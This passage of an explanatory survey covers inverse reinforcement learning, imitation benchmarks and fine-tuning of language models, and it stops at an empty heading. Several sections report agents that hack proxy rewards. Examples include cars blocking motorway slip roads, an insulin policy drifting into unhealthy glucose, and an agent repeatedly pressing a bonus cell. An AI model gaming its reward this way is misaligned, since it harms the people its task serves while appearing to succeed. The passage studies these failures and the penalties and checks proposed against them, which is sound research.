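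Not every pair of environments is different enough to identify the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if shaping the true reward one way in one environment and another way in the other gives the same altered reward, the data can't distinguish it from the original. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also study two demonstrators with the same reward, and give a condition for identifying it that a program can check from the transition probabilities.

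These results assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads, so S′-redistribution doesn't arise. The state must therefore include whatever people care about. If the state is only "at the start of the short route", the reward for continuing changes when the flowers disappear, and the theorems don't apply.

They also assume that the learner knows the policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly this assumption can mislead. In their example, the demonstrator prefers one of two states, but its actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in the other. The two environments pass the test for being different, yet the demonstrator's behaviour fits the opposite reward almost as well as the true one. A learner that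 adopted the opposite reward would do very badly in a third environment where actions matter.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. In a simplified picture, each of two environments narrows the reward down to a line, and the true reward lies where the lines cross. If the lines are nearly parallel, a small error in either moves the crossing point a long way. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the loss in any new environment that is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), where θ is the relevant angle. Reducing θ from 60 degrees to 6 makes the bound about 90 times larger.

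Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers to environments similar enough to it. Their result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, because it limits how large the rewards can be. If the rewards for wet and dry tiles were 1 and −1 instead of 1,000 and −1,000, the change to 51–49 would shift the averages by only 0.02.

Both guarantees require a demonstrator who is noisy in a known way and visits every state often enough, and their constants are enormous. For the usual kind of noise, one factor in the bound for two demonstrators is e^(2RH/τ), where R is the largest reward, τ is the noise level and H is 1/(1 − γ). With R and τ both 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, that factor alone is nearly 500 million. The bound covers the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's test on a simulated grid was more encouraging. One demonstrator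 acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the inferred reward then transferred better to a south wind.

If different environments are so useful, a designer may want to choose them on purpose. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for this:

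1. Collect demonstrations in each available environment in turn until the reward estimate is reliable enough to guide the search.
2. Work out which environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.
3. Ask the demonstrator to perform the task there, update the estimate and go back to step 2.

After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that rival methods needed to learn an equally transferable reward. Flores could change the environment by making the pot heavier or the counter more slippery, which takes less work than recording hundreds of extra pours. However, the designer has to supply the list of features, and the theory assumes that the reward is a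 weighted sum of them. If no available environment separates two of the features, some error will remain in environments that do separate them.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the new situations arise on their own. Their agent acts for a person in a series of tasks, and whenever it surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The aim is to keep these surprises few. This would suit the garden, where a wrong turn adds two steps, but not a task in which the first surprise is that the agent spills scalding coffee on a child's hand.

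### People who plan badly

All of this assumes that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. People forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation in systematic ways that random noise doesn't capture.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a pair: a reward function, and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A learner that watches the person sees only the policy that the pair produces. The walker's behaviour fits all of these pairs:

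| What the walker wants | How the walker plans |
|---|---|
| To spare the flowers without walking too far | Well |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the reward |
| To take exactly the actions the walker takes | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To trample the flowers and walk as far as possible | Always does the worst thing for that goal |

Any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Recordings from more gardens don't help, since each such pair of planner and reward can predict what the walker does in every garden. If a machine can't rule out any reward, then whatever policy it follows, there is some reward under which its shortfall from the best return is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

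Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, does little to rule out the walker who wants nothing or the walker who wants to take exactly the actions they take. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Running a pair's planner on its reward yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Given the policy, a few more lines of code are enough to build either walker, so both are within a small constant of the simplest pair in complexity.

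The reversed pair is just as easy to build. Its reward is the true reward with a minus sign in front, and its planner is the true planner with an added first step that removes the minus sign. The policy is the same and the program is barely longer, so simplicity gives almost no reason to choose the true reward over its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that a full account of human bias needs many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, both between and within cultures.

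This part of the argument is weaker. Human behaviour is very complex, and the shortest way to describe it may be in terms of people's actual goals and planning. The same kind of construction would also threaten physics, because one could always replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, and few physicists worry about that. But this hardly matters in physics because, as Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. The choice between two rewards with identical predictions does matter, because a capable machine may set out to maximise one of them. For example, the reversed pair predicts the walker perfectly, but a machine that competently pursued that pair's reward would trample every flower bed it could reach.

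So the conjecture may be wrong, but the problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on it.

### A wrong model of human error

In practice, designers choose one model of human error and infer the reward from it, rather than searching over all possible planners. This gives a definite answer, but it may be the wrong one.

Suppose the walker has the flower reward but fails to notice the turning to the gravel path on 12% of walks, for reasons unrelated to the stakes. A learner is given the penalty of 1 point per step and has to infer the penalty for crossing flowers. It assumes that people err more when less is at stake, so it takes the 12% error rate to mean that the two routes differ by 2 points, and infers a flower penalty of 4 instead of 10. This mistake is harmless in the original garden, because the gravel is still the better route. But in another garden, where the gravel path takes 12 steps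 and the short route still takes 4, the walker would choose the gravel (−12 points against −14), while a machine with the inferred reward would cross the flowers (−8 against −12).

Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how wrong each standard model can be before the inferred reward fails even in the training environment. If the learner needs the correct ranking of all policies, the noisy models tolerate a wrong noise level but no other error. If it needs only the correct optimal policies, one of the two standard noisy models works as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error in either case.

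Skalse and Abate also show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the learner is even slightly wrong about how the demonstrator's environment works or how much the demonstrator discounts the future. None of the models meets the condition for being robust to small changes in the demonstrator's policy either, so a slight difference in behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. This matters because a learner always estimates the policy from a limited number of recordings.

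More realistic models of human choice help. Researchers have built into inverse reinforcement learning the psychological findings that people don't discount the future at a constant rate and that they often avoid risk. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that a wrong model of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a better model reduces them. But Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human choice will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow areas.

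### Adding assumptions or other data

People infer one another's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour alone can't supply these. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few modest ones will be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data.

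Some assumptions of this kind are hard to object to, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. This rules out a walker who wants to trample flowers and always fails, but not one who, only on Tuesdays, wants to trample them and acts against that goal. Further assumptions would rule out the second walker too, but eventually the designer has to move from excluding absurd cases to deciding which of a person's habits are mistakes. Someone who works every weekend may be ambitious or may be unable to stop. A machine that treats the habit as a goal will help the person work more, while one that treats it as a mistake will try to prevent it.

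Another approach is to ask people which of two whole trajectories they prefer, which is one of the sources of information about rewards that Skalse and colleagues compare with demonstrations. These questions can cover events that never occur in training, like a walk to the shed with no flowers in the way. In principle, they can remove the ambiguity that causes trouble in new environments. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards lead to the same preferences between all possible lotteries over trajectories, they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. Neither changes which policy is best in any environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

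Nobody could answer that many questions, but a few well-chosen ones might be enough. In the garden, the learner would need to ask only, "Which way would you go if the flowers weren't there?" To use the answer, the learner has to assume that the walker understands the question, can predict their own choice and is telling the truth. Answers are also behaviour, so a planner that reverses a person's actions could reverse their answers too. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the order of the questions can change what even sincere people say about their own values.

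## Experiments in simulated worlds

Recordings of the walker don't determine which way an imitator will go once someone has dug up the flowers. In a simulation, an experimenter can remove the flowers and see which way the imitator goes.

### What cloning lacks

Imitators that match visits often do much better than clones when there are few recordings. To find out why, Ghasemipour and colleagues compared cloning with AIRL and with FAIRL, which applies cloning's forward KL to visits. They trained demonstrators for four simulated robots by reinforcement learning, recorded 4, 16 or 32 runs of each, and kept only one step in twenty. With 32 recordings, the average returns over three training runs were:

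| Simulated robot | Cloning | AIRL | FAIRL | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 872 | 8,347 | 8,302 | 8,418 |
| Ant | 147 | 5,984 | 6,365 | 6,978 |
| Walker | 726 | 4,433 | 4,807 | 4,874 |
| Hopper | 2,253 | 3,425 | 3,428 | 3,460 |

Given FAIRL's scores, the direction of the KL divergence cannot be the main reason. Ghasemipour and colleagues credit matching the demonstrator's states. They leave open whether a mode-seeking divergence also helps, because testing that would require demonstrators who do the same task in several distinct ways.

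DAgger compares only actions, yet it scored slightly higher than the other methods on all four robots. Like AIRL and FAIRL, but unlike cloning, it trains the imitator in states that the imitator itself reaches. This suggests that the choice of statistic may matter less than whether the imitator learns about the consequences of its own mistakes.

The thinned recordings also put cloning at a disadvantage, because AIRL and FAIRL can make up for the missing data by training in the simulator. With enough demonstrations, cloning can catch up, as it did in Swamy and colleagues' tests.

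A high score in the original environment can also require very little understanding. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, wrote a program for Hopper that finds the most similar recorded state and repeats the action taken there. It scored 3,530, compared with 3,536 for their demonstrator. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, they replayed one recorded sequence of actions without looking at the state. That averaged −105, above the −110 usually required to count the task as solved. Neither program contains anything one could call a goal; they work because each new run starts almost exactly where a recorded one did.

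### Changing the scene but not the task

A test of intent has to keep the goal the same and change the surroundings. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test, in which a simulated robot with a gripper, seen from above, moves around a square workspace with coloured blocks and coloured regions. There are eight tasks. In the simplest two, the robot pushes a block to the opposite corner or drives into a region. In others it gathers the blocks that match a region's colour, lines up all the blocks, finds a duplicate of a given block, or removes the one block whose colour doesn't match its region. In the last two it sorts jumbled blocks by colour or by shape.

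For each task, people gave demonstrations from a single starting layout, and each training run used ten of them. Toyer and colleagues then tested the imitators in changed scenes, with no further training. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is what a robot gets for doing nothing. The averages across tasks were:

| Change from the demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Positions shifted by up to 5% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
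| Slightly different friction and motor strength | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| New number of blocks, as well as new layout, shapes and colours | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| All the changes that apply to the task | 0.19 | 0.19 |

(The last row is higher than the one above it because it includes the two simplest tasks, in which the number of blocks never changes.)

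GAIL did better than cloning in the original scene, but it had no lead when all the changes were combined. New colours lowered GAIL's score more than cloning's. On the task of finding a duplicate block, GAIL fell from 0.98 to 0.23 and cloning from 0.89 to 0.60. So the method that reproduced the demonstrations more faithfully was not reliably better at achieving their purpose in a new scene.

Most of these failures look like incompetence. In the task of removing the mismatched block, the robot drove in much the same forward arc wherever it started. Robots also froze or went the wrong way when a block had a new colour. A robot that freezes in front of a blue block may have learned that the task concerns red blocks, or it may no longer recognise the object as a block, and we can't tell which from the score. Few of the robots skilfully completed some other task, which would be clear evidence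 of a wrong goal.

The camera had a larger effect than the choice between cloning and GAIL. By default, the robot's view turned and moved with it. When Toyer and colleagues gave GAIL a fixed view of the workspace instead, its score for driving into a region of a new colour rose from 0.40 to 0.95, while its score for a region in a new place fell from 0.71 to 0.08. With the moving view, the robot had learned to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. The recordings and the matched statistic were the same in both cases, but the camera view changed which situations gave the network similar images.

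Other remedies helped less. Slightly shifting and rotating the training images made cloning more robust to small displacements, but scores for new layouts stayed low. Training on all eight tasks at once lowered cloning's average for new colours from 0.39 to 0.30, perhaps because the network used colour to tell the tasks apart.

Toyer and colleagues also tried apprenticeship learning, which matches feature averages, and could not get it to work on most tasks. They write that pushing a block to the corner was the one exception, but they report a score of 0.00 for that task and 0.51 for driving into a region. They blame the features. A network had produced 32 of them by learning to compress and reconstruct images from the demonstrations, and on some tasks it reconstructed other scenes badly. The experiment therefore shows how feature matching performs when the features come from the demonstrations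 alone, but gives little evidence of how well it would do with features a person had chosen for the task.

The demonstrations could have been ambiguous, so Toyer and colleagues chose starting layouts that rule out the obvious misreadings. They also left out some tests, such as moving the block to a random place in the corner task, where the demonstrations don't show whether the goal is the top left corner or whichever corner is opposite the block. The low scores therefore come from tests that a person could have worked out how to do. Toyer and colleagues mention that 14-month-old infants can repeat what they saw someone do with an object even when its colour or shape, or the room, has changed.

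### Reusing a reward after the change

An imitator that has inferred a reward can use it to practise in the new environment, which the robots in MAGICAL were not allowed to do. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL this way. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot supplied the demonstrations, and the experimenters then disabled two of its legs, so the old way of walking no longer worked. In another, a point had to get round a wall to reach a goal, and the experimenters then moved the gap to the other side.

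In both tests, a reward that scored only states was useful for training a new policy, but one that could also score actions was not. In the maze, the policy trained on the state-only reward did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The robot with two working legs walked when trained on the state-only reward, but did less than half as well as when trained on the true reward.

This is some of the best evidence that inferring a reward can help where copying behaviour can't. But the goals suited AIRL, which needs the true reward to depend only on the state, as a reward for being further forward or nearer to a target does. The goals were also simpler than what most demonstrators want, and Toyer and colleagues object that goals like "run forward" are trivial.

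### Cues that stop working

Sometimes an imitator has all the information it needs and uses the wrong part of it. In 2019, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this causal confusion. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose each stop lasts 20 time steps. In 19 of them the light is already on from the step before, so an imitator that brakes whenever the light is on predicts 95% of the braking correctly without looking at the road. When it drives by itself, it never brakes, because it brakes only if the light is already on, and the light comes on only after it brakes.

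De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in Atari games by printing the previous action on the screen. Imitators with this extra information predicted the recorded actions well but played worse. They proposed training a policy that can work from any subset of the inputs, and then finding the right subset by letting the policy play or by questioning the demonstrator.

Matching visits would expose the driver who waits for the light, because a car that never stops visits very different states from one that does. It would not help with a cue that works throughout the training environment and fails only later. For example, if every child in the recordings wears a school uniform, an imitator that brakes for uniforms matches both actions and visits perfectly there, but fails during the holidays, when children wear other clothes.

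A different problem arises when the demonstrator knows something that the imitator can't observe. Suppose each of Flores's customers orders either regular or decaffeinated coffee and then has five cups. Flores hears the order, but the robot has no microphone. Customers frown at 10% of the right cups and 90% of the wrong ones. Flores always pours what the customer ordered, so in the recordings he never changes pots while serving a customer, whether or not the customer frowns.

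A clone has to guess which coffee to serve first. It has learned from the recordings that each cup is the same as the last and that frowns make no difference, so it gives half of its customers the wrong coffee five times in a row. In the recordings, the first cup is perfect evidence of the order, and the clone treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence. More recordings would not correct the error, because they would show the same pattern.

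With DAgger, Flores would watch the robot pour and tell it which pot he would use next. After most frowns, he would tell it to change pots. A robot that changed pots after every frown would get only 10% of the later cups wrong. GAIL's discriminator could detect that there were too many frowns, but it would also penalize the robot for changing pots, because Flores never changes pots himself.

### Mazes and substitute objects

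More recent tests make it harder to succeed by repeating a recorded movement. Gavenski and Rodrigues introduced Labyrinth, in which an imitator sees a picture of a whole maze and has to move from one corner to the other. They used 100 mazes for training and different sets of 100 for validation and for the final test. In mazes of 5 by 5 squares, the proportions solved were:

| Method | Training mazes | Test mazes |
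|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 37% | 2% |
| DAgger | 57% | 4% |
| GAIL | 61% | 3% |
| Cloning, trained ten times as long | 100% | 34% |
| Cloning with a larger network | 100% | 53% |

Gavenski and Rodrigues write that pure imitation does better here than methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, a group in which they include GAIL. Their results don't support this for cloning, because GAIL solved more mazes than cloning in training, validation and testing. In testing, GAIL solved 3% and cloning 2%, but this is a difference of one maze, so it isn't evidence that either method is better.

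In the last two rows, cloning on the same recordings rose from 2% to 53% when the network was larger. That improvement is far bigger than any difference between the three methods in the table. As in MAGICAL, the design of the network mattered more than the statistic being matched. This doesn't show that cloning is the best method for mazes, because nobody tried GAIL or DAgger with the larger network.

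Labyrinth mostly measures skill, because the goal is marked in the picture. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) requires the robot to work out the purpose as well. The robot receives a video of a person doing a task and has to do it in a scene of its own, at one of four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the scene is unchanged. At the second, the objects have moved. At the third, the robot gets different objects of the same kind, such as loose tea instead of a tea bag. At the hardest, it gets an object with a different function. For example, it may have to fill a cup from a tap instead of a teapot, or mix matcha powder instead of steeping a tea bag.

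Zhou and colleagues tested nine models in fifteen versions, all trained on a collection of more than 20,000 paired recordings of people and robots. On tasks that were missing from the training data, the best success rate was 13% in simulation and 29% on real robots. (Their abstract puts every model below 13%, which does not fit either figure.) They then gave four of the models ten demonstrations of each new task and tested them on real robots, with people judging the results:

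| The robot's scene | Average of four models | XSkill | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same objects, same places | 42% | 53% | 44% |
| Same objects, new places | 42% | 57% | 35% |
| Different objects of the same kind | 39% | 56% | 37% |
| Object with a different function | 29% | 29% | 28% |

XSkill learns skills common to human and robot movement, and π0.5 is the model that Black and colleagues used to clean unfamiliar homes. Each figure for a single model comes from about 75 attempts.

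Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is inferring the purpose and achieving it by other means. Success does fall at the hardest level, especially for XSkill, but a robot can fail there for two reasons. It may not infer that the goal is to fill the cup, or it may infer this but be unable to work the tap. The results for π0.5 suggest that the second reason accounts for some of the failures. Instead of the video, that model receives a detailed written description, checked by people, which includes the intent of the task. Its success rate still fell from 37% to 28% when the object's function changed.

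The Imitator Game shows how far robots can adapt. In 2020, nearly every imitator in MAGICAL failed when the layout was new. In 2026, the robots in The Imitator Game succeeded as often on average with a new layout as without one, although they had far more training data, including examples of every kind of change. The paper doesn't compare matching actions with matching visits, so it can't show which conveys intent better.

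### Staying close to a trusted policy

Imitation can also support learning from rewards. Designers often have an imperfect reward, called a proxy, and a policy that they trust to behave acceptably, which may itself be an imitator. They train the system to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the trusted policy. The penalty can depend on how far the system departs in the actions it takes or in the states it visits.

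Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared the two in *Correlated Proxies*. They consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. For example, average speed is a fair proxy for good traffic while cars behave as human drivers do. A system that maximised average speed used self-driving cars to block the slip roads onto a motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moved faster, but the drivers behind the blockage never got onto it. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when optimising a reasonable proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the trusted policy.

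They proved a guarantee for penalties on visits. It uses the χ² divergence, which is the sum of (new share − old share)² / old share over all state-action pairs, where the shares are the two policies' proportions of visits. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward, and both gains are in standard deviations under the trusted policy, then:

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

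Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 0.5. If χ² is 0.36, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.175. If χ² is 1, the bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen. The guaranteed gain is smaller when a system raises its proxy score by entering unfamiliar situations, because the correlation may not hold there.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on actions can give such a guarantee in general. In their example, a policy can slip from a good state into a bad one and never return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a trusted policy that slips with probability 1% at each step makes half of its discounted visits to the good state. Doubling the probability of a slip to 2% reduces that share to a third, yet the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities in the good state is only 0.004. If the proxy gives the bad state a higher reward, the gain easily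 outweighs the penalty, and moving the discount factor closer to 1 shrinks the penalty further without reducing the harm. Cloning's score has the same weakness, as shown by the robot that flooded the counter by pouring hastily once in a hundred times.

The experiments covered five settings:

- In traffic, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on total commuting time.
- In a simulated pandemic, the system sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
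- In glucose control, the system gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which every plant looks watered.
- In the language task, a small reward model supplies the proxy, and a larger and more robust one stands in for the true reward.

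The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Penalty on actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
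| Penalty on actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Penalty on state-action visits, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as actions |
| Penalty on state-action visits, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as actions |
| Penalty on state visits only, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | not tested |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

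Penalties on state-action visits did better than penalties on actions in all four settings where the two differ. The contrast was sharpest in glucose control. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the trusted policy in its actions, but the small reductions added up until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. At every strength Laidlaw and colleagues tried, the action penalty did no better than keeping the trusted policy unchanged. A penalty on visits achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward.

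The advantage is sometimes smaller. In traffic, both kinds of penalty achieved most of the possible improvement, while in the pandemic, the χ² penalty on state-action visits achieved only about 11% of it. Counting only the states visited, and not the actions taken, helped in the pandemic but nearly eliminated the improvement in traffic. The results therefore depend on what the visits record as well as on whether the penalty uses them.

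All of these figures also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy cannot measure. The theorem suggests a strength, but it depends on r, which the designer would have to estimate. However, penalties on visits worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions.

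### Why the two penalties coincide for a single response

The language column has no separate figures for visits because the two penalties are the same there. If a whole response counts as one action, each run is a prompt followed by a response. The share of visits that go to a given prompt and response is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt. Training changes only the second factor. Divergences like KL and χ² depend on the ratio of the new share to the old one, and the probability of the prompt cancels out of that ratio, leaving the ratio of the action probabilities.

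Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for KL, the same holds when each token is a separate action. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the logarithm of the text's probability is a sum over its tokens, and the KL over visits is the sum of the KLs at each step, with later steps discounted. At the flooded counter, by contrast, one hasty pour leads to the same wet state as a dozen, and visits to that state accumulate.

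They expect the two penalties to diverge once designers train language models on long conversations or on work with software tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the entire transcript, the replies of users and tools have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel just as the prompt does, and the two KLs are still equal. The KLs can differ if the designer counts visits to something coarser, such as the condition of a company's database. Many different transcripts can end with the database deleted, and a penalty on visits to that condition could be severe even if each step towards it looked ordinary.

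For single responses, the only remaining difference is the choice of divergence. If a response is 1,000 times as probable under the model as under the trusted policy, it contributes 6.9 to the average that KL takes (the log of the ratio) and 999 to the one χ² takes (the ratio minus one). The χ² penalty therefore falls more heavily on text that the trusted policy would almost never write. In the language task, its final score was slightly higher than KL's, 16.94 to 16.81, and its results varied less between training runs.

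### Improvement without staying close

A penalty for departing from the trusted policy discourages good departures as well as bad ones. If a better policy has to enter a state that the trusted one never enters, the χ² penalty on visits is infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy stays within states the trusted one visits, and their bound still can't certify any improvement.

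Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to avoid this trade-off by checking what the system learns from instead of how far its behaviour has moved. Their method starts with experience that contains no reward hacking, from which the agent learns an estimate of the reward. It then handles each new experience as follows:

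1. If the reward is close to what the agent's estimate predicted, keep the experience.
2. If not, train two copies of the agent for a short time, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. Score the behaviour of both copies by the agent's current estimate of the reward.
4. Keep the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

In one test, an agent is meant to move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives 5 extra points whenever the agent presses it. An ordinary learner presses it over and over, which moves the box down. With the check, the agent discards the experience of getting the extra points, because the copy that learns from it neglects the box and so scores worse by the agent's existing estimate. In a version where collecting the points doesn't interfere with moving the box, the agent keeps the experience.

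Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the flaw each time. On the robot tasks, agents that stopped learning after the initial data did much worse, so the check still allowed the agent to improve substantially.

The method depends heavily on the experience the agent starts with. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this experience in a safe version with the flaw removed, which a designer can build only after finding the flaw. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they seldom triggered the false reward. In most of the tests, the agent also used the simulator's true physics to predict what its two copies would do. In a grid world where a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered, the experimenters supplied a model in which the bucket has no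 such effect, so the agent did not have to find out that the plants were still dry.

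## Language-model experiments on tokens, features and whose text is scored

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to predict each token of a recorded answer from the prompt and the prefix, the part of the answer before that token. During training, the prefix is always the demonstrator's writing, even where the model would have written something else. Like all behavioural cloning, it matches action probabilities in the demonstrator's states. When the model is used, it continues prefixes it wrote itself.

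If a model happens to repeat a sentence, the likeliest continuation may be to repeat it a third time, because people seldom write the same sentence twice in a row and the training data contain few examples of how to carry on from there. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, fine-tuned a model on 25,000 stories that people had posted on Reddit. The model's stories then lost coherence, got stuck in loops and beat human stories less often than before.

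*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measures the mismatch in models that handle both images and text. For 1,000 prompts with long recorded answers, it adds up the KL divergence between a teacher model and its student, token by token. The total is larger when the student continues its own prefixes than when it continues the recorded ones, and the gap widens as the text gets longer. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, describe a sign of mismatch that can be measured without a teacher. If a model's text were distributed like human text, the model's average uncertainty about the next token would stay level through a long passage. In practice it rises, even for models that predict human text well.

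This problem is usually called exposure bias. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) proves a limit on how much harm it can do, but only if the student writes every prefix at most a fixed number of times as often as the teacher does. That condition fails if the student writes a prefix that the teacher never would.

Researchers have tried to reduce the mismatch by comparing features of whole passages instead of single tokens, and by scoring the model's own text instead of the demonstrator's. The feature-based methods also have the model generate text, so their results don't cleanly separate the effects of the two changes.

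### Matching the average features of a passage

In energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), the method of Jelassi and colleagues, a feature map φ turns a context and its continuation into a long list of numbers. The loss is:

loss = average over contexts c of ‖E[φ(c, model's continuation)] − E[φ(c, human continuation)]‖²

The double bars and the square stand for the sum of the squared differences. The loss is zero when the model's average features match the human averages in every context. The data usually contain only one human continuation per context, so the program uses that continuation's features in place of the human average. This raises the loss by the variation among human continuations, which doesn't depend on the model, so training still pushes the model in the same direction.

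The feature map is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. It reads the text, and the program records its internal activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. The model being trained writes several continuations of eight tokens for each context, and each continuation ŷ earns a reward:

r(ŷ) = 2φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2φ(ŷ)·E[φ(ỹ)]

Here y is the human continuation and ỹ is a typical continuation from the model. The first part, the alignment term, rewards resemblance to what the person wrote. The diversity term penalises resemblance to what the model already tends to write.

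Suppose people answer a question politely 70% of the time and bluntly 30%, and φ is (1, 0) for a polite answer and (0, 1) for a blunt one. If the model answers politely 90% of the time, the average reward is 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.4 for a polite answer and 2 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = +0.4 for a blunt one. Training makes the model blunter until it answers politely 70% of the time, when both rewards are zero. With the alignment term alone, polite answers would always get a higher reward (1.4 against 0.6), and the model would end up answering politely every time.

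Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, here whether a program passes its tests. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100,000 coding questions. The table gives the best results for each method:

| | Next-token loss on held-out text | Feature mismatch | Solved with one answer | Solved within 16 tries |
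|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |
| EBFT | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at solving problems but much worse at predicting what people write. EBFT improved both without using the tests, and it predicted held-out human answers better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly for that. Jelassi and colleagues think this is because their loss, with rescaled features, approximates a divergence that behaves like KL when model and data are close. On raw code without questions, EBFT and supervised fine-tuning predicted equally well, but EBFT still solved more problems.

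All the training code was in Python. On problems in eight other programming languages, supervised fine-tuning lowered the proportion solved from 50.6% to 46.5%, while EBFT raised it to 52.4%. So the skill learned through EBFT carried over better to languages that the demonstrations didn't cover, though the goal of a coding problem is the same in every language.

It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from the features. A feature network with random weights did only modestly worse than the trained one, and a larger trained network did no better. A random network has learned nothing about meaning, although it still gives different texts different features. This suggests that much of the benefit may come from scoring what the model writes, largely regardless of the features.

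Jelassi and colleagues suspect that their features are nearly rich enough to determine the whole distribution of continuations, but they haven't shown it. Each continuation also starts from a human-written context, so in training the model never generates more than eight tokens past human text. The feature mismatch also fell at longer lengths, but the loss doesn't directly compare distant parts of a long answer, such as the end and a promise made at the start.

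### Multiplying a check by a discriminator's score

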